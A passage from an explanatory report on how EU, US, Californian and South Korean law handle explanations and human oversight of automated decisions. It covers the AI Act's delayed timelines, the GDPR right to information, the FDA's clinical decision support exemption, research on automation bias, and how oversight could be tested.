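| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III systems | Providers | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex I systems | Providers | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |
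| Article 86 | Deployers | 2 August 2026 (unchanged) |

Articles 13 and 14 are therefore not yet binding in December 2026. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date is still 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right before then.

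The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

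### The right to information about automated decisions

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separately entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The omnibus left this right unchanged. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

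The Court explained what "meaningful" requires in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough.

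The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually used" matter because a bank could ask a language model to write a fluent justification for a refusal afterwards. If other factors produced the refusal, the customer would contest the wrong reasons.

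### The US test for medical software

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. A 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the FDA interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued earlier that month, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics.

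Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

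An article in the National Law Review lists what developers should disclose to make this review possible, including the software's inputs, methods, data sources, testing and limitations, along with information about the particular patient.

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional has to decide. It may conclude that the professional can't independently review a recommendation meant for a time-critical decision. This fits the evidence that people check less when checking takes more effort. But the guidance doesn't define "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

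Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will now also accept a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It isn't clear that the change makes clinicians less careful. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong top suggestion more often when it came in a ranked list, although the lists also contained different mistakes.

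The test's weakness is that it depends on whether professionals *can* review the basis of a recommendation, not on how often they notice when the recommendation is wrong. The trial in which heatmaps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased AI used X-rays, so that kind of software would be regulated anyway. The software in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues is closer to the exempt kind, and showing clinicians which details had influenced the AI didn't protect them from its wrong recommendations.

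From January 2025, another federal rule required developers of certified health record software to show users such as clinicians up to 31 facts about the predictive tools they supplied, including the training data and test results. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement.

### California, South Korea and other countries

Businesses that use automated technology to make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare must comply with California's regulations by 1 January 2027. They will have to tell people about the technology beforehand and, on request, explain how it used their personal information and what the outcome was. People can often opt out.

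The regulations don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Just clicking "approve" isn't enough, but the regulations don't require evidence that the person catches errors.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and lending. Companies must plan how to explain the AI's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible, and must arrange for people to supervise it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as other countries that require human involvement in some automated decisions, though their rules are less specific than the EU's.

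### Contesting, auditing and catching errors

The small average effect of explanations on accuracy is weak evidence of how useful they are to someone contesting a decision, because that person often knows things the decision-maker doesn't. In the earlier loan example, the applicant knew their income was about to rise, but the loan officer might not have.

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people because of errors in their data and rightly refuses 900. Without explanations, 10% of each group appeal, so only 10 of the 100 appeals are justified. If the bank tells people which data it used, perhaps 60 of the wrongly refused will spot the error and appeal, along with 45 of the others, so 60 of the 105 appeals are justified. The bank would then correct 50 more mistakes, even though its loan officers were no more accurate. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones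 by comparing who appeals with and without an explanation.

The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) makes a legal argument for the same right, which is that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Explanations can also show respect by letting people see the reasons for a decision about them and respond. Experiments on accuracy could not refute that argument, but a false explanation would undermine it.

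An auditor needs different information, including results from many cases and access to the system. An auditor who could change a defendant's race and rerun the bail model would have been more likely than most of the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study to notice that the model used race. A duty to explain individual decisions therefore can't replace audits.

The experiments are most relevant to Article 14 and the FDA's test, which both rely on a person to notice when the AI is wrong. They also suggest that some of the information Article 13 requires could be useful. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people how well an AI does on particular groups of cases could make their decisions more accurate. But Article 13 requires this kind of information only in the instructions to the deployer, which the person reviewing the outputs may never read.

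### Do oversight duties assume too much?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some tried to make oversight "meaningful", for example through explanations. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He adds that the policies can make matters worse, because agencies can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

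This criticism also applies to how several laws define their scope. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and California's regulations can stop applying when a human is sufficiently involved, and the FDA exempts some software partly because a professional can review the software's reasoning. If the reviewer seldom catches errors, the people affected lose a legal protection and the review does little to replace it.

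An overseer with full power to overrule an AI can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of these but overturns 40 of the 950 right decisions. That leaves 70 wrong decisions, even though the reviewer could understand, override and stop the system as Article 14 requires. The review might still be worthwhile if the 20 corrected mistakes were much more harmful than the 40 new ones.

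The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise Article 14's approach to automation bias. The article requires providers to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but awareness may not change what they do. In one study mentioned earlier, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students followed its advice. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act puts most of the responsibility on providers, while the causes of automation bias include working conditions that deployers control. For example, a provider can't stop a deployer from giving each reviewer 300 cases a day.

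In several experiments, people recognised some wrong AI advice, and a few displays helped them do so. Green's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic if it means that people can never supervise AI well. But the results varied so much between tasks that lawmakers can't assume oversight will work in a new setting.

### What a test of oversight would require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch, or expressly require anyone to measure that share. Technical standards could add these requirements. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published, and it covers quality management.

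*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the main choice as one between checklists and experiments with users. Checklists are cheaper but may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments give better evidence, but their results may not apply in other settings.

Such an experiment would need cases with known right answers, including some the system actually gets wrong. The participants should be the people who will do the job, with their usual workload and time limits. Testers would have to report how many wrong outputs people accept and how many right ones they reject, not just overall accuracy. They should also compare the results with those of the AI alone and of people who don't see the explanation or warning being tested.

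The number of cases is a practical problem. To estimate the share of errors that people catch to within about 10 percentage points, testers need roughly:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² = 96 wrong outputs

This assumes the judgments are independent. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would need to judge about 1,900 cases to see 96 errors. Testers could include more errors than usual to save time, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than they would be at work. One solution is to add a few cases with known errors to reviewers' normal work over several months, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them.

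Someone must also decide in advance what result is good enough, based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Providers could test the display before selling a system, and deployers could test it again with their own staff. An update that changes the AI's errors would require a new test.

Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead. If the evidence showed that human overseers missed too many errors, the agency could not use their presence to justify the system.
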